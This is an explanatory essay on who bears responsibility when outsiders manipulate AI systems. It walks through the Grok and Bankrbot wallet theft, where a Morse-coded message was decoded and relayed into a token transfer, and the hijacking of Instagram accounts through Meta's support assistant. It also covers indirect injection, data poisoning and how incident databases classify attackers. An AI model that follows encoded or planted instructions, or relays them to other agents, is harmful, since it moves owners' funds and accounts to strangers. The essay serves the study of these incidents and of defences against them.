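# Who Is Responsible When Outsiders Manipulate an AI System into Causing Harm

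## What does it mean for an outsider to turn an AI system against people?

People who neither built an AI system nor run it can still make it do harm. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, act on text, and much of that text comes from strangers in posts, emails, web pages and shared files. A model that only answers questions can do limited damage this way. But companies now give models tools and permissions to carry out tasks in several steps, and a stranger's text can make such an AI agent transfer money or leak a mailbox. It is then not obvious who should be held responsible for the loss, because one company made the model, another may have connected it to the money, and the person who wrote the text has often disappeared. All of this happened in a small, fairly well documented cryptocurrency theft in May 2026.

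### The Grok and Bankrbot theft

The theft involved two automated accounts on the social network X. One belongs to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies publicly to users who tag it. The other, Bankrbot, belongs to the cryptocurrency service Bankr and makes trades and transfers that people request in ordinary language. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service. It had created one for Grok, according to statements by Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*.

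In March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token, Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr, as Peaster recounts in *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (2025). Grok's replies went on to trigger the creation of 17 tokens, and Bankr's developers then set their bot to stop responding to Grok, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). Grok's share of the trading fees came to more than $182,000, according to the Chinese-language news site BlockTempo, and this is presumably how that wallet came to hold so much DRB. BlockTempo's article also reproduces a post of 7 March 2025 in which Bankr's founder, 0xDeployer, wrote that Grok had been "swindled" out of fees, meaning that somebody had got the chatbot to send them away. The founder therefore knew fourteen months before the theft that strangers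 could persuade Grok to give away its funds.

On 4 May 2026, an attacker took tokens from Grok's wallet without stealing a key or breaking any encryption. The attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr Club Membership, a one-off digital token (NFT), as a gift, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. The membership gives a wallet wider powers to transfer funds, and according to Rivera Campos in *How Grok got prompt-injected* (2026), it lifted the usual limits on transfers. The attacker then posted a message to Grok in Morse code and asked for a translation. Grok replied in public with the plain English, which tagged Bankrbot and asked it to send 3 billion DRB to a particular address. Bankrbot treated this as a transfer request from the account that owned the wallet, so it signed the transfer and broadcast it on Base, the blockchain network that held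 the tokens. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile was gone within minutes.

Bankrbot should have ignored the reply. An earlier version of the agent had a fixed block on anything Grok posted. 0xDeployer said the block was there to keep one language model from passing malicious instructions to another. Bankr later rewrote the agent and left the block out.

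The attacker returned most of the money, 80% according to 0xDeployer, who said that Bankr would discuss the rest with the DRB community. Accounts differ on how this happened. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, a summary of an analysis by the blockchain security firm SlowMist, says that after a negotiation the attacker returned 80 to 88% and kept the remainder as an unofficial bug bounty (the reward that companies pay to people who report flaws). The DRB Task Force, a group of token holders, [called the whole affair theft](#) and said, according to BeInCrypto, that the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. The sale within minutes and the vanished profile fit the Task Force's version much better than they fit a security test.

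Other details are also less certain than headlines suggest. Published values for the tokens range from $150,000 to $200,000. SlowMist gives $174,570, while *Incident 1556* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives about $200,000. John notes in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* that the original message is gone and nobody captured its exact text, so the Morse code is known only from posts about the attack. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found the membership token already in the wallet, rather than sending it as a gift.

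Bankr and SlowMist also disagree about who held the wallet. Bankr says that it has neither custody of the wallet nor its keys, and that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. SlowMist calls the wallet custodial and says Bankr generated it. The disagreement matters because a firm that holds other people's money usually owes them more care than a firm that only supplies software.

### The parties

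The roles are easiest to see when different parties fill them. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a software firm connects it to patient records and email, and a hospital uses the resulting assistant. Then a stranger sends the hospital an email whose text makes the assistant forward a patient's file. The laboratory is the developer, the software firm is the integrator, and the hospital is the deployer. The stranger is an outsider, a person who influences the system only through what it reads, and the patient is the victim.

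In the Grok case, each company holds more than one role. xAI developed Grok, connected it to the feed of posts on X and runs it there, so it is the chatbot's developer, integrator and deployer. It had also bought X in March 2025, so it owned the platform that carried the attacker's post. Bankr runs Bankrbot and is also the integrator whose choices bear most directly on the theft, because it connected public text to wallets. Each role applies only to a particular system. xAI developed Grok but, as far as published accounts show, had no part in building Bankrbot. The attacker deployed neither system, although the AI Incident Database lists the X user as a deployer alongside Bankr.

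xAI's relation to the wallet is peculiar. Bankr created it automatically, and xAI held no administrative keys, as Rivera Campos points out. Yet if control of the X account is control of the wallet, as Bankr maintains, then the wallet was xAI's to control, whether or not anyone at xAI had wanted it.

The victim is no easier to identify. The tokens were in a wallet attached to a chatbot's account, and a chatbot cannot own property. People who held DRB elsewhere faced a price swing when the attacker sold. The returned money went to Bankr, and DRB holders argued among themselves over the remaining fifth. Anyone suing would first have to show that the loss was theirs.

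### Why text can work as a command

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program, for instance, never runs what a customer types into the name field as a command. A language model lacks this separation. It receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request and any email or web page it has to read as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and it produces the continuation that its training has made likely. Developers mark which text came from whom and train models to give some sources more weight than others, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source but doesn't rule it out.

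Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions instead of those of the people the model serves. The news article *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* attributes this weakness to training that pushes models to comply with requests whenever they can, and to their inability to reliably distinguish a user's own instructions from the content of an untrusted email. Developers respond with filters that flag suspicious instructions. Attackers encode or encrypt their text because a filter can only catch what it recognises. A string of Morse code, for example, looks harmless to the filter, and the model then decodes it.

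How often models fall for planted text varies a good deal. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 and the lighter Claude Haiku each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which had hostile instructions in the material the agent had to read. Opus resisted five of the six and fell for a fake address in some documentation. Haiku fell for the same address and tried to follow two other hostile instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked those attempts. Twenty runs is very few, and the experimenters had told the agents that they were on a test network, which may have affected how careful they were. A capable model in late 2026 apparently resists most such attempts, but a success rate of one in six is enough for a thief who can keep trying.

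In the Grok case, Grok may not have been confused at all. Translating Morse code is a reasonable thing to ask of a chatbot. If Grok only decoded the message and posted the result, it did its ordinary work, and the text became an order only when Bankrbot treated the translation as the account holder's wish. CryptoSlate reads the case this way and calls it a failure of control over the wallet. According to the AI Incident Database, however, the user asked Grok both to translate the message and to relay it to Bankrbot, in which case Grok did more than translate. Nobody can settle this without the deleted post, and it affects how much of the failure is attributable to xAI's model.

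### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for this sort of failure long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler had its own permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

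The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it used that right on a file name the user had chosen. Hardy explained that the compiler drew authority from both the user and the system and had no way to track which one justified a given action. A program becomes a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its legitimate authority to do something they have no authority to do themselves. Hardy proposed using capabilities, which are references that both name a file and carry permission to use it. With capabilities, users can give a program access only to files they could already access themselves.

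Bankrbot fits the description closely. It had legitimate power to sign transfers from the wallet, and it used that power for somebody who had none. The Grok theft differed in having two deputies in a row. Bankrbot would not have acted on the attacker's own post because it needed a request from Grok's account, which Grok supplied.

The parallel between Hardy's compiler and a language model is imperfect. The compiler took a file name through a field meant for file names, and a programmer could in principle list every such field and check it. With a language model, any sentence in any document may act as an instruction, so no such list is possible. Limiting what a program may do still works well for language models, but Hardy's assumption that the program can distinguish requests from other input no longer holds.

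Nobody would hold a compiler responsible for the lost bills in the older case. Responsibility in the newer case likewise has to fall on people and companies, because Grok has no money to pay with and no duties to breach. Headlines about Grok being fooled obscure this by making the chatbot sound like a participant in the crime, perhaps a gullible one.

### Three positions, and a different kind of crime

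In direct prompt injection, an outsider manipulates the system by talking to it. Any service that takes messages from the public is open to this. The attacker needs an account and their messages are logged, but as the Grok case shows, they can easily abandon the account and delete their posts.

An outsider can also plant text where the system will later read it, which is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker never has to contact the system or the victim. Willison described an early example in *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (2025). Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts each time it answered a question, so a person could publish a post containing an unusual keyword and some instructions, and anyone who later used that keyword would get an answer the poster had designed. The demonstration he cites only produced advertising in verse. The potential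 harm is greater with agents. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, includes planted text meant to make an agent send a summary of its user's inbox to an outside address, and text that claims urgency to make an agent send a small cryptocurrency payment without the user's confirmation. In these cases, an innocent user triggers the harm by asking for help with email.

A single attack can be both direct and indirect. Grok received the Morse code message directly, while Bankrbot received the same instruction indirectly, through a public post that Grok had written.

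In the remaining position, the outsider interferes with what the system is built from. They may slip documents into a model's training data so that the model misbehaves when some trigger appears, or tamper with a software package that an agent depends on. The outsider can finish months before the system goes into service, and one success may reach every company that uses the model or the package. The deployer is then badly placed to notice the fault, because it arrives inside a product that seems to work. The developer or supplier had a better chance of noticing it, since it chose which data or code to include.

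None of these people runs the system they exploit, unlike criminals who use an AI tool much as its maker designed it to work, but for a bad end. According to The Information's *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, a group called CyberCartel ran a web of AI agents against more than 400 financial targets in Latin America. The criminals were the deployers, and the agents served the people who operated them. The group did not reach its targets through an AI system that served someone else, and there was no integrator whose customers had trusted it with their wallets. One can still ask whether the developers should have refused or noticed.

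The line is harder to draw with public chatbots, because the outsider is also a user. Whoever sent the Morse code used Grok for translation, which is one of its intended uses. A workable test is to ask whose authority the system exercised when it did the harm. CyberCartel directed its own agents, whereas the sender of the Morse code had no right to the wallet and got Bankrbot to use someone else's authority over it. By this test, a person who talks a chatbot out of its safety rules to get help with a fraud belongs with CyberCartel, because the system used only that person's own permissions.

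### Cause, payment and repair

Arguments about cases like this one often fail to separate the questions of who caused the loss, who must pay for it, and who must repair the system.

Analysis of causation usually starts with but-for causes, the factors without which the harm would not have happened. In the Grok theft, these include the attacker's message, Grok's public reply, Bankrbot's readiness to act on that reply, Bankr's omission of the block from its rewrite, and probably the membership token. The but-for test doesn't rank these causes, which partly explains why the published diagnoses each point to a real cause but draw attention to different parties. SlowMist identified the root cause as Bankr's direct conversion of Grok's output into transfers. Bankr said in a statement that an exploit "got grok to issue a transfer instruction". The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked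 Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to the AI system's malfunction.

Causing a loss is also not the same as doing wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent a stranger its whole stock of tokens, worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, after the stranger had asked for about $320. The request was a but-for cause of that loss, just as the Morse code was a but-for cause of the other loss. But asking for money is not theft, and the incident was reportedly an error.

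Law and contract determine who pays for harm, and that isn't always whoever caused it. The law makes employers pay for harm that their employees cause, and it sometimes excuses a careless party because a criminal acted later. An insurer can go further and ignore how the harm came about. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* discusses a check that compares a payment's recipient and amount with limits registered beforehand, so the result would be the same however the attacker had persuaded the agent. Compensation also depends on who can actually pay. By their own account, the DRB holders recovered most of the money because they worked out who the attacker was. Had the attacker stayed anonymous, anyone seeking compensation would have had to turn to Bankr or xAI.

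Repair depends on who can change the system and has little to do with fault. After the theft, Bankr restored a stricter block on Grok's account and offered wallet owners further controls, including a switch that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies posted on X. The attacker could not have made these changes, however guilty. Bankr had reason to make them whether or not it owed anyone money, because the return of 80% of the money did not fix the weakness. A repair also has to last. Bankr had closed the same gap in March 2025 but reopened it in a rewrite.

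## Where do AI incident databases put the attacker?

Companies rarely have to tell the public when one of their AI systems causes harm, so researchers rely heavily on databases of news reports. These databases sort the people and companies in each case into roles. The AI Incident Database (AIID), which includes the Grok theft, has no role for an outsider who manipulates somebody else's system. Its editors list that person as a deployer, alongside the company that runs the system.

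### The four fields

Editors of the AI Incident Database work from a public guide, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets out four fields for the parties and systems in an incident. The *alleged developer* built, trained, supplied or materially produced the AI technology. The *alleged deployer* selected, operated, implemented, authorised or "intentionally used the system" in the real-world setting. The *harmed or nearly harmed parties* are the people, companies or interests, such as privacy, that suffered damage or came close to it. The *implicated systems* are the products, models and platforms that were involved. In this second version of the guide, from October 2026, typical deployers include attackers as well as employers, schools and law firms.

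The deployer field is probably this wide because many of the database's cases concern people who use AI tools for fraud or deception. Someone who generates a fake video to cheat investors does run the tool, so Atherton and McGregor count the creators of deepfakes as deployers. The word suits an outsider much less well, because a stranger who talks to a company's customer service bot didn't choose the system and had no say in what it may do.

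The fields also have no separate category for an integrator, a company that connects a model to data and tools. An integrator could count as a developer because it supplied the product, or as a deployer because it implemented it. Editors may enter it as both, as they did with Bankr in Incident 1556, the AI Incident Database's record of the theft from Grok's wallet. That record lists the deployers as Bankr, the general class of cryptocurrency service providers, and the X user who took the tokens. It lists xAI only as a developer, although xAI runs Grok on X.

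Part of the problem is that the record covers two systems, Grok and Bankrbot, but the website merges all the entries into one sentence about "an AI system", so readers can't tell who deployed which system. The entry follows the guide because the X user intentionally used Grok. But Bankrbot moved the tokens, and the user had no control over how Bankrbot worked.

When an attacker plants text for a system to find, even the word "used" fits poorly. A person who hides instructions in a web page may never open the assistant that later reads them. Someone who slips documents into a model's training data has arguably helped to produce the model, which would make them a developer. The list of typical deployers presumably settles both cases in practice, because it explicitly includes attackers, but the definition alone would not.

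### The Instagram hijackings

The same question arises in a larger case, in which hackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant for access. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account and that the assistant would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Meta had a reason to automate this work, since recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks of exchanges with a ticketing system, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026).

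On 31 May, instructions for exploiting the assistant spread through Telegram channels. In a video that pro-Iran hackers posted there, the attacker connects from an internet address near the target's home town, requests a password reset and chooses to chat with the assistant. The attacker then asks it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sends that address a one-time code, which is enough to reset the password. The message that 404 Media reproduces is a polite request of a few short sentences, with no disguised instruction or attempt to override the assistant's rules.

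Reported targets included the Obama White House account, the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, the retailer Sephora and the app researcher Jane Manchun Wong. Hackers briefly defaced the first two accounts with pro-Iranian images and messages. They also claimed to have seized several short account names, allegedly worth more than half a million dollars on resale. People who lost their accounts complained that they had no way to report the problem to a human.

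The hijackings had begun well before the video appeared. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. Hackers may have known of the flaw for longer. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions Telegram messages, reviewed by 404 Media, suggesting that the flaw had existed for several months.

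Meta calls the figure of 20,225 an upper bound, as The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* notes, though some press reports, including one in this week in security, wrongly gave it as "at least" 20,225. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the Attorney General of Nebraska about 37 users there, explains why. The company counted users who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), whose passwords somebody had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Some of those supposed intruders may have been the rightful owners. The Maine listing doesn't show whether the total covers the whole world or only the United States.

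Meta switched the assistant off on the day it discovered the hijackings and cancelled the reset links that the faulty process had produced. It required a security check for every account that might be affected and told those users to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the email check before bringing the tool back and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. Hackers were still taking over accounts a day after Meta had declared the problem resolved, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*. The Maine listing gives 19 June as the date Meta notified users and shows that it offered them no identity theft protection.

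### A manipulated model or a missing check?

Most news reports described hackers tricking a chatbot. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher who spoke to Krebs on Security, compared the bots to human support staff, whom criminals also talk into handing over other people's accounts. Meta, however, told regulators that the tool itself "functioned as intended" and that the fault was a bug in a separate code path. The system should have rejected any email address that didn't match the account, but it sent the reset link to whatever address the person supplied.

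The other evidence mostly supports Meta's explanation, though Meta had an obvious interest in protecting its AI's reputation. The hackers needed no clever wording. Both they and Meta said that two-factor authentication stopped them, so a check outside the conversation worked where one existed. Meta planned to fix the email check and didn't mention changing the model. The assistant was still a confused deputy, because it could start a password reset and did so for people who had no right to one. But the attack doesn't seem to have depended on any weakness specific to language models, since an ordinary web form with the same bug would have sent out the same links.

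It is unclear whether Meta also expected the assistant to verify identities. The assistant did its job if Meta relied entirely on the code to catch impostors, but "functioned as intended" is too favorable a description if Meta also relied on the assistant. This matters less for dividing responsibility than it would in the Grok case, because Meta made the assistant, connected it to account recovery and ran it, so there was no second company to blame.

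Meta's explanation raises the question of whether this was an AI incident at all. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. They exclude, for example, a case in which conventional access controls expose the data of a company's AI programme and no AI component causes the exposure. A missing email check looks similar. But the hijackings stay within scope because the guide's definition of an AI system includes the tools and workflows around a model, and one of its examples is a chatbot that can change account credentials. This seems the right choice for anyone interested in responsibility, since a model can't give away an account unless it has access to tools of this kind.

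The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1510* describes "an AI system deployed by Meta, Instagram and hackers". It therefore lists as deployers both the company that failed to check email addresses and the people who exploited that failure. The record cites only two sources, both early news articles, and the editors mark its date, 31 May, as approximate. Under the guide, the first choice is the date on which the harm occurred, so the date should be 17 April, based on the official notices.

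### Roles taken from the EU AI Act

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, cite the AIID's record of the Meta case as an example of why they rejected the database's labels. They wanted to know whether companies listed in the United States had warned investors about the kinds of AI harm that later occurred, so they had to establish which company was behind each incident. They took their roles from the EU AI Act, under which a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. They code Meta as both provider and deployer, and the hackers as neither. They do not list Instagram separately, because they name a brand by the company that answers for it.

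The classification here depends mostly on the phrase about authority. The hackers used the assistant, but Meta had set it up and given it its powers. CyberCartel, by contrast, ran its agents against banks solely under its own authority. The coding rules follow this distinction fairly closely. Someone who uses an AI tool to run a scam for money counts as a deployer, whereas a lone harasser falls under personal use. The rules also treat an attack on an AI system as a different type of risk from an attack that uses one.

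Allmendinger and colleagues record manipulation in a separate field. The coder first decides whether the harm arose from the provider's intended use or from misuse. For misuse, the coder then notes whether the deployer, a user or a third party carried it out. A third party can be an attacker "acting on or through the system". The Instagram hackers fit that description, but they also opened a chat as any user might, and the rules don't cover someone who is both a user and a third party.

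They also code an upstream provider, the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. This is often the company that trained the underlying model. In that case, the "provider" is the company called the integrator above, which can easily mislead readers who move between the two sets of terms. The hospital example, in which a stranger's email makes an assistant forward a patient's file, would be coded roughly as follows.

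| Party | Role | AIID field | EU-based coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that trained the model | Developer | Developer | Upstream provider |
| Software firm that connected it to records and email | Integrator | Developer, deployer or both | Provider |
| Hospital that runs the assistant | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Stranger who sent the email | Outsider | Deployer | No role, but noted as third-party misuse |

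The EU-based coding separates all four parties, which the AIID fields can't do, but that doesn't show how reliably coders can apply it. The study covers 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and a similar catalogue called AIAAIC, and 6,129 came from the OECD's incident monitor. Claude Opus 5.5 coded every incident from its record and the articles cited there, supporting each label with a quotation. The smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of the incidents.

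Allmendinger and colleagues measured agreement between the two models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86–0.92 for providers and 0.66–0.84 for deployers. By the usual conventions, even the lowest value is substantial agreement. But deployers were clearly harder to identify than providers, even with a legal definition and a page of written rules, so some of the AIID's difficulty comes from the cases themselves. The figures may also slightly overstate the method's reliability, because two models from one company could share the same misreadings. A human coder checked 100 incidents and reached a kappa of 0.92 with Opus, but that figure pools all the labels and doesn't show how well the model identified deployers.

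The study attributes 3,828 incidents to malicious actors, including fraud, influence campaigns and cyberattacks carried out with AI. In 1,706 of these (45%), the sources name neither the maker of the AI tool nor whoever used it. The study's coding rules treat a bare category such as "scammers" as unknown. An AIID editor with the same article would enter "scammers" as the deployer, because under the AIID's guide an informative class is preferable to an empty field. A completed deployer field in the AIID may therefore not identify any particular person or company.

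The 45% is not an estimate for manipulated systems like Bankrbot or Meta's assistant. The study excludes the Meta hijackings from its 3,828 incidents because it classes them as an attack on an AI system. In such cases, it is usually possible to name the company that ran the system but not the attacker.

The recoding, like the AIID's labels, suits its purpose. A study of filings with the US securities regulator doesn't need to include a role for hackers, because they don't submit such filings. One filing does bear on Meta's responsibility. In its annual report of 29 January 2026, before it extended the assistant to every account, Meta warned investors that its AI work exposed it to "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". The warning is general, but Meta can hardly claim that nobody there had thought of such attacks. Allmendinger and colleagues remark that Meta later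 added AI agents to its warnings without acknowledging that the risk had materialised. If they mean the report of 30 April, the one they compare, the criticism seems unfair, because Meta says it discovered the hijackings a month after filing it.

### Tay and the older records

The AIID has not always treated people who manipulate a chatbot as its deployers. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and removed it within 24 hours, after it posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages, at least some of which users had provoked. The AI Incident Database's *Report 923* is a news article with a headline about trolls teaching the bot racist statements. The Forward's *Microsoft’s A.I. Twitter Robot Praises Hitler, Endorses Trump, Denies Holocaust* reported at the time that Microsoft blamed hostile users.

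Those users intentionally used the system, so they are deployers under the current guide. But in March 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* listed Microsoft and "Taybot", the chatbot itself, as the developers and deployers, and Twitter users as the harmed party. The entry therefore included the people who goaded the chatbot, if at all, only among those harmed.

The Tay record's age explains its difference from the later records better than the users' conduct does. The Tay users only talked to a public chatbot, as Microsoft had invited them to do, but whoever asked Grok for a translation could make the same argument. Atherton and McGregor apply the current rules to new and actively revised records and leave the rest for organised clean-ups, where they give high priority to products that earlier editors had entered as developers or deployers. So Tay is weak evidence that editors treat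 similar cases differently today. It gives a stronger reason not to count attackers in the deployer field across the years, because some of any increase would come from changes in tagging. The guide includes the same warning about all counts of this kind.

### Flaws that nobody has exploited

The AIID treats a vulnerability in a company's system differently before anyone exploits it, though it can be just as serious. Its editors distinguish an incident from an issue, which is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Atherton and McGregor class a vulnerability report as an issue unless it documents harm from exploitation, and they presume that a proof-of-concept demonstration is not an incident. Under these rules, Willison's example of a planted post that made Grok 3 answer in advertising verse would be an issue, as would the results of a benchmark like LivePI.

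A flaw can also produce an incident without doing any damage if a real target came close to harm and something outside the system prevented it. A bank employee stopping a customer from paying a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice counts as near harm, but a robot shutting down after detecting its own abnormal movement usually doesn't. Similarly, a prompt injection attack can become an incident if a clerk happens to notice it, but generally not if the model or its filter refuses it. The database therefore records few successful defences, and nobody can use it to work out what proportion of attacks succeed.

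The OECD's monitor makes a similar distinction under different names. It calls an event an incident if an AI system has contributed to actual harm, even indirectly, and a hazard if harm could plausibly follow. A flaw that somebody has demonstrated but nobody has exploited would be an issue in the AIID and, at most, a hazard in the monitor. The two schemes seem to differ on near misses. The AIID counts them as incidents, whereas under the OECD's wording an event that only came close to causing harm looks like a hazard.

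Editors decide what counts as an incident in the AIID, while the OECD monitor's software collects news stories and classifies them automatically. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts*, which carries an "AI generated" label, classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard because the harm had already occurred and Meta had confirmed it. Allmendinger and colleagues screened the monitor's entries again for actual harm before using them.

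The monitor's entry on the hijackings has fields for the affected stakeholders, the industry and the types of harm, but none for the attacker. The hackers appear only in the title and prose. The explanation of why the event counts as an incident attributes the harm to the chatbot, citing "a malfunction in its security logic". This treats the check as part of the AI system, whereas Meta places it outside.

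If a researcher had found the missing email check on 16 April and reported it to Meta, the AIID would have recorded an issue at most, and very possibly nothing, even though Meta's mistake would have been the same. A company's incident count therefore depends on what attackers did with its flaws as well as on how careful it was, which is a good reason not to use the count as a measure of fault.

### What the deployer field is for

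Atherton and McGregor would agree with that last point, which is central to the defence of their scheme. The fields exist to help people find records. Editors pair a specific name with a broader class, so Waymo also appears under developers of automated driving systems. The class lets readers compare a record with others without losing the precision of the name. The guide states that an implicated system need not be solely responsible, that a title is not a finding of legal liability, and that a high count is not automatically a measure of culpability. The website also puts the word "alleged" in front of the roles.

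There is also a practical argument for the wide field. Early news coverage often lacks the facts an editor needs to decide whose authority a system exercised, and the entry for Incident 1510 is based on two early articles. The wide field lets the editor record the hackers' part without deciding that question. The OECD's entry, by contrast, has no field for the attacker.

This is a fair answer to the charge that the AIID blames the wrong people, though few visitors who see that hackers "deployed" Meta's assistant will go on to read the guide. It is less helpful to someone looking for cases in which an outsider turned a company's system against its customers. A search for hackers among the deployers returns the Instagram hijackings, but by the guide's rules it should also return any gang that ran its own AI tools, as CyberCartel did. Only the first kind of case necessarily involves a company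 whose precautions failed. The searcher has to open each record to tell them apart, even though the fields are meant to help people find cases. A separate field for misuse by a third party would mostly solve this. Editors would have one more decision to make per record, and they could leave the field blank when the sources are unclear.

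## Do causal taxonomies and security incident schemas describe these events better?

Researchers can also classify incidents by cause. The AIID has several taxonomies of causes and harms alongside its role fields. VERIS, a vocabulary that security professionals use to record break-ins and data leaks, has a separate field for the attacker and describes the outsider better than any of the AI schemes do. But it tends to leave out the company whose mistake let the outsider in, even though that company matters just as much for dividing responsibility.

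### The MIT causal taxonomy

The most prominent causal taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks gathered from earlier publications. The repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* briefly defines the taxonomy's three fields. *Entity* is "AI" when a risk is due to an AI system's decision or action, and "human" when it is due to a person's. *Intent* is "intentional" when the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" when it is an unexpected one. *Timing* is before or after deployment. Each field also has an "other" value for unclear cases.

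The AI Incident Database applies these fields to real incidents, with one value per field, and treats the entity as the main cause. An incident involving an injected agent has two plausible main causes. In the hospital example, these are the assistant and the stranger who emailed it, and only the stranger wanted the patient's file to leak. The definition of intent refers to pursuing a goal but doesn't specify whose, so a coder could justify any of four combinations. "AI, unintentional" suggests a malfunction, "AI, intentional" suggests a machine with its own plans, and "Human, unintentional" suggests a programmer's mistake. "Human, intentional" is probably the best choice because it reflects the stranger's plan, but it applies equally well to CyberCartel, which ran its own agents against banks.

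The database's totals suggest that it sometimes combines one party's act with another's goal when coding an incident. Of 988 classified incidents, 699 have an AI as the main cause, 281 a human and 8 something else, while 416 are coded as intentional. At least 127 intentional incidents must therefore have an AI as their main cause, even if all the incidents with other causes were intentional. Some of the 127 may involve systems that people designed to deceive, which the definitions give as an example of intentional risk. But in most of them the goal was presumably a person's, and the three fields don't record whether that person built the system, ran it or tricked it.

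The timing field adds little, since 958 of the 988 incidents fall after deployment. It is also a poor fit for tampering with training data, where the outsider acts before deployment and the harm comes afterwards.

Simon Mylius, who works on the classification project, used an automated process to produce the codings behind these figures, and the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* advises readers to treat the patterns as illustrative. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which applies the same taxonomy to the same database, puts the share of intentional incidents at 51%, compared with 42% in the totals above. The shares may differ because the two sources cover different periods.

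MIT's companion taxonomy of risk domains does better. It has a subdomain for attacks on AI systems and separate ones for people who use AI for cyberattacks or fraud, so the hospital's stranger and CyberCartel could go in different subdomains. But the subdomains overlap, since the fraud one covers anyone who uses an AI system to gain an advantage over others by cheating, which fits the Grok thief too. Another subdomain, for AI systems that lack robustness, fits Bankrbot.

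### Harms, failures and reporting forms

The AIID also hosts the AI Harm Framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An event qualifies as AI harm under this framework only if it has four elements: an entity that suffered harm, a harmful event, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). Coders then separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). They can also describe other entities involved, including an attacker, but none of the four elements requires one. This is reasonable for a framework about harm, because patients whose records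 are released lose their privacy in the same way whether a stranger or a software bug released them.

The requirement of a direct link is hard to apply when two systems act in sequence. Bankrbot's behaviour led directly to the loss from Grok's wallet, but Grok only posted a sentence, so a strict coder might leave Grok out.

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) classifies the technical causes of incidents. Its three headings in the AI Incident Database are the system's goal, its technology and its technical failure, and annotators mark each label as known or potential. All three describe the system, so the attacker can appear only indirectly, through the weakness they exploited. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) discuss the record of a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. The method behind GMF identified the cause as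 "distributional bias", roughly meaning skewed training data. They point out that fuller information might have revealed a more precise cause, such as the instructions given to the people who rated the chatbot's answers during training.

GMF is also hard to apply to the Grok theft. If Grok only translated a message, and did so correctly, there was no technical failure for GMF to record, even though the theft could not have happened without Grok.

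The OECD has tried to standardise what AI incident reports contain. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, which countries can adopt for voluntary or compulsory reporting. They began with 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification of AI systems, the AIID, the OECD's own incident monitor and its portal on product recalls. They kept those that appeared in at least three of the four and added some that supplied essential details.

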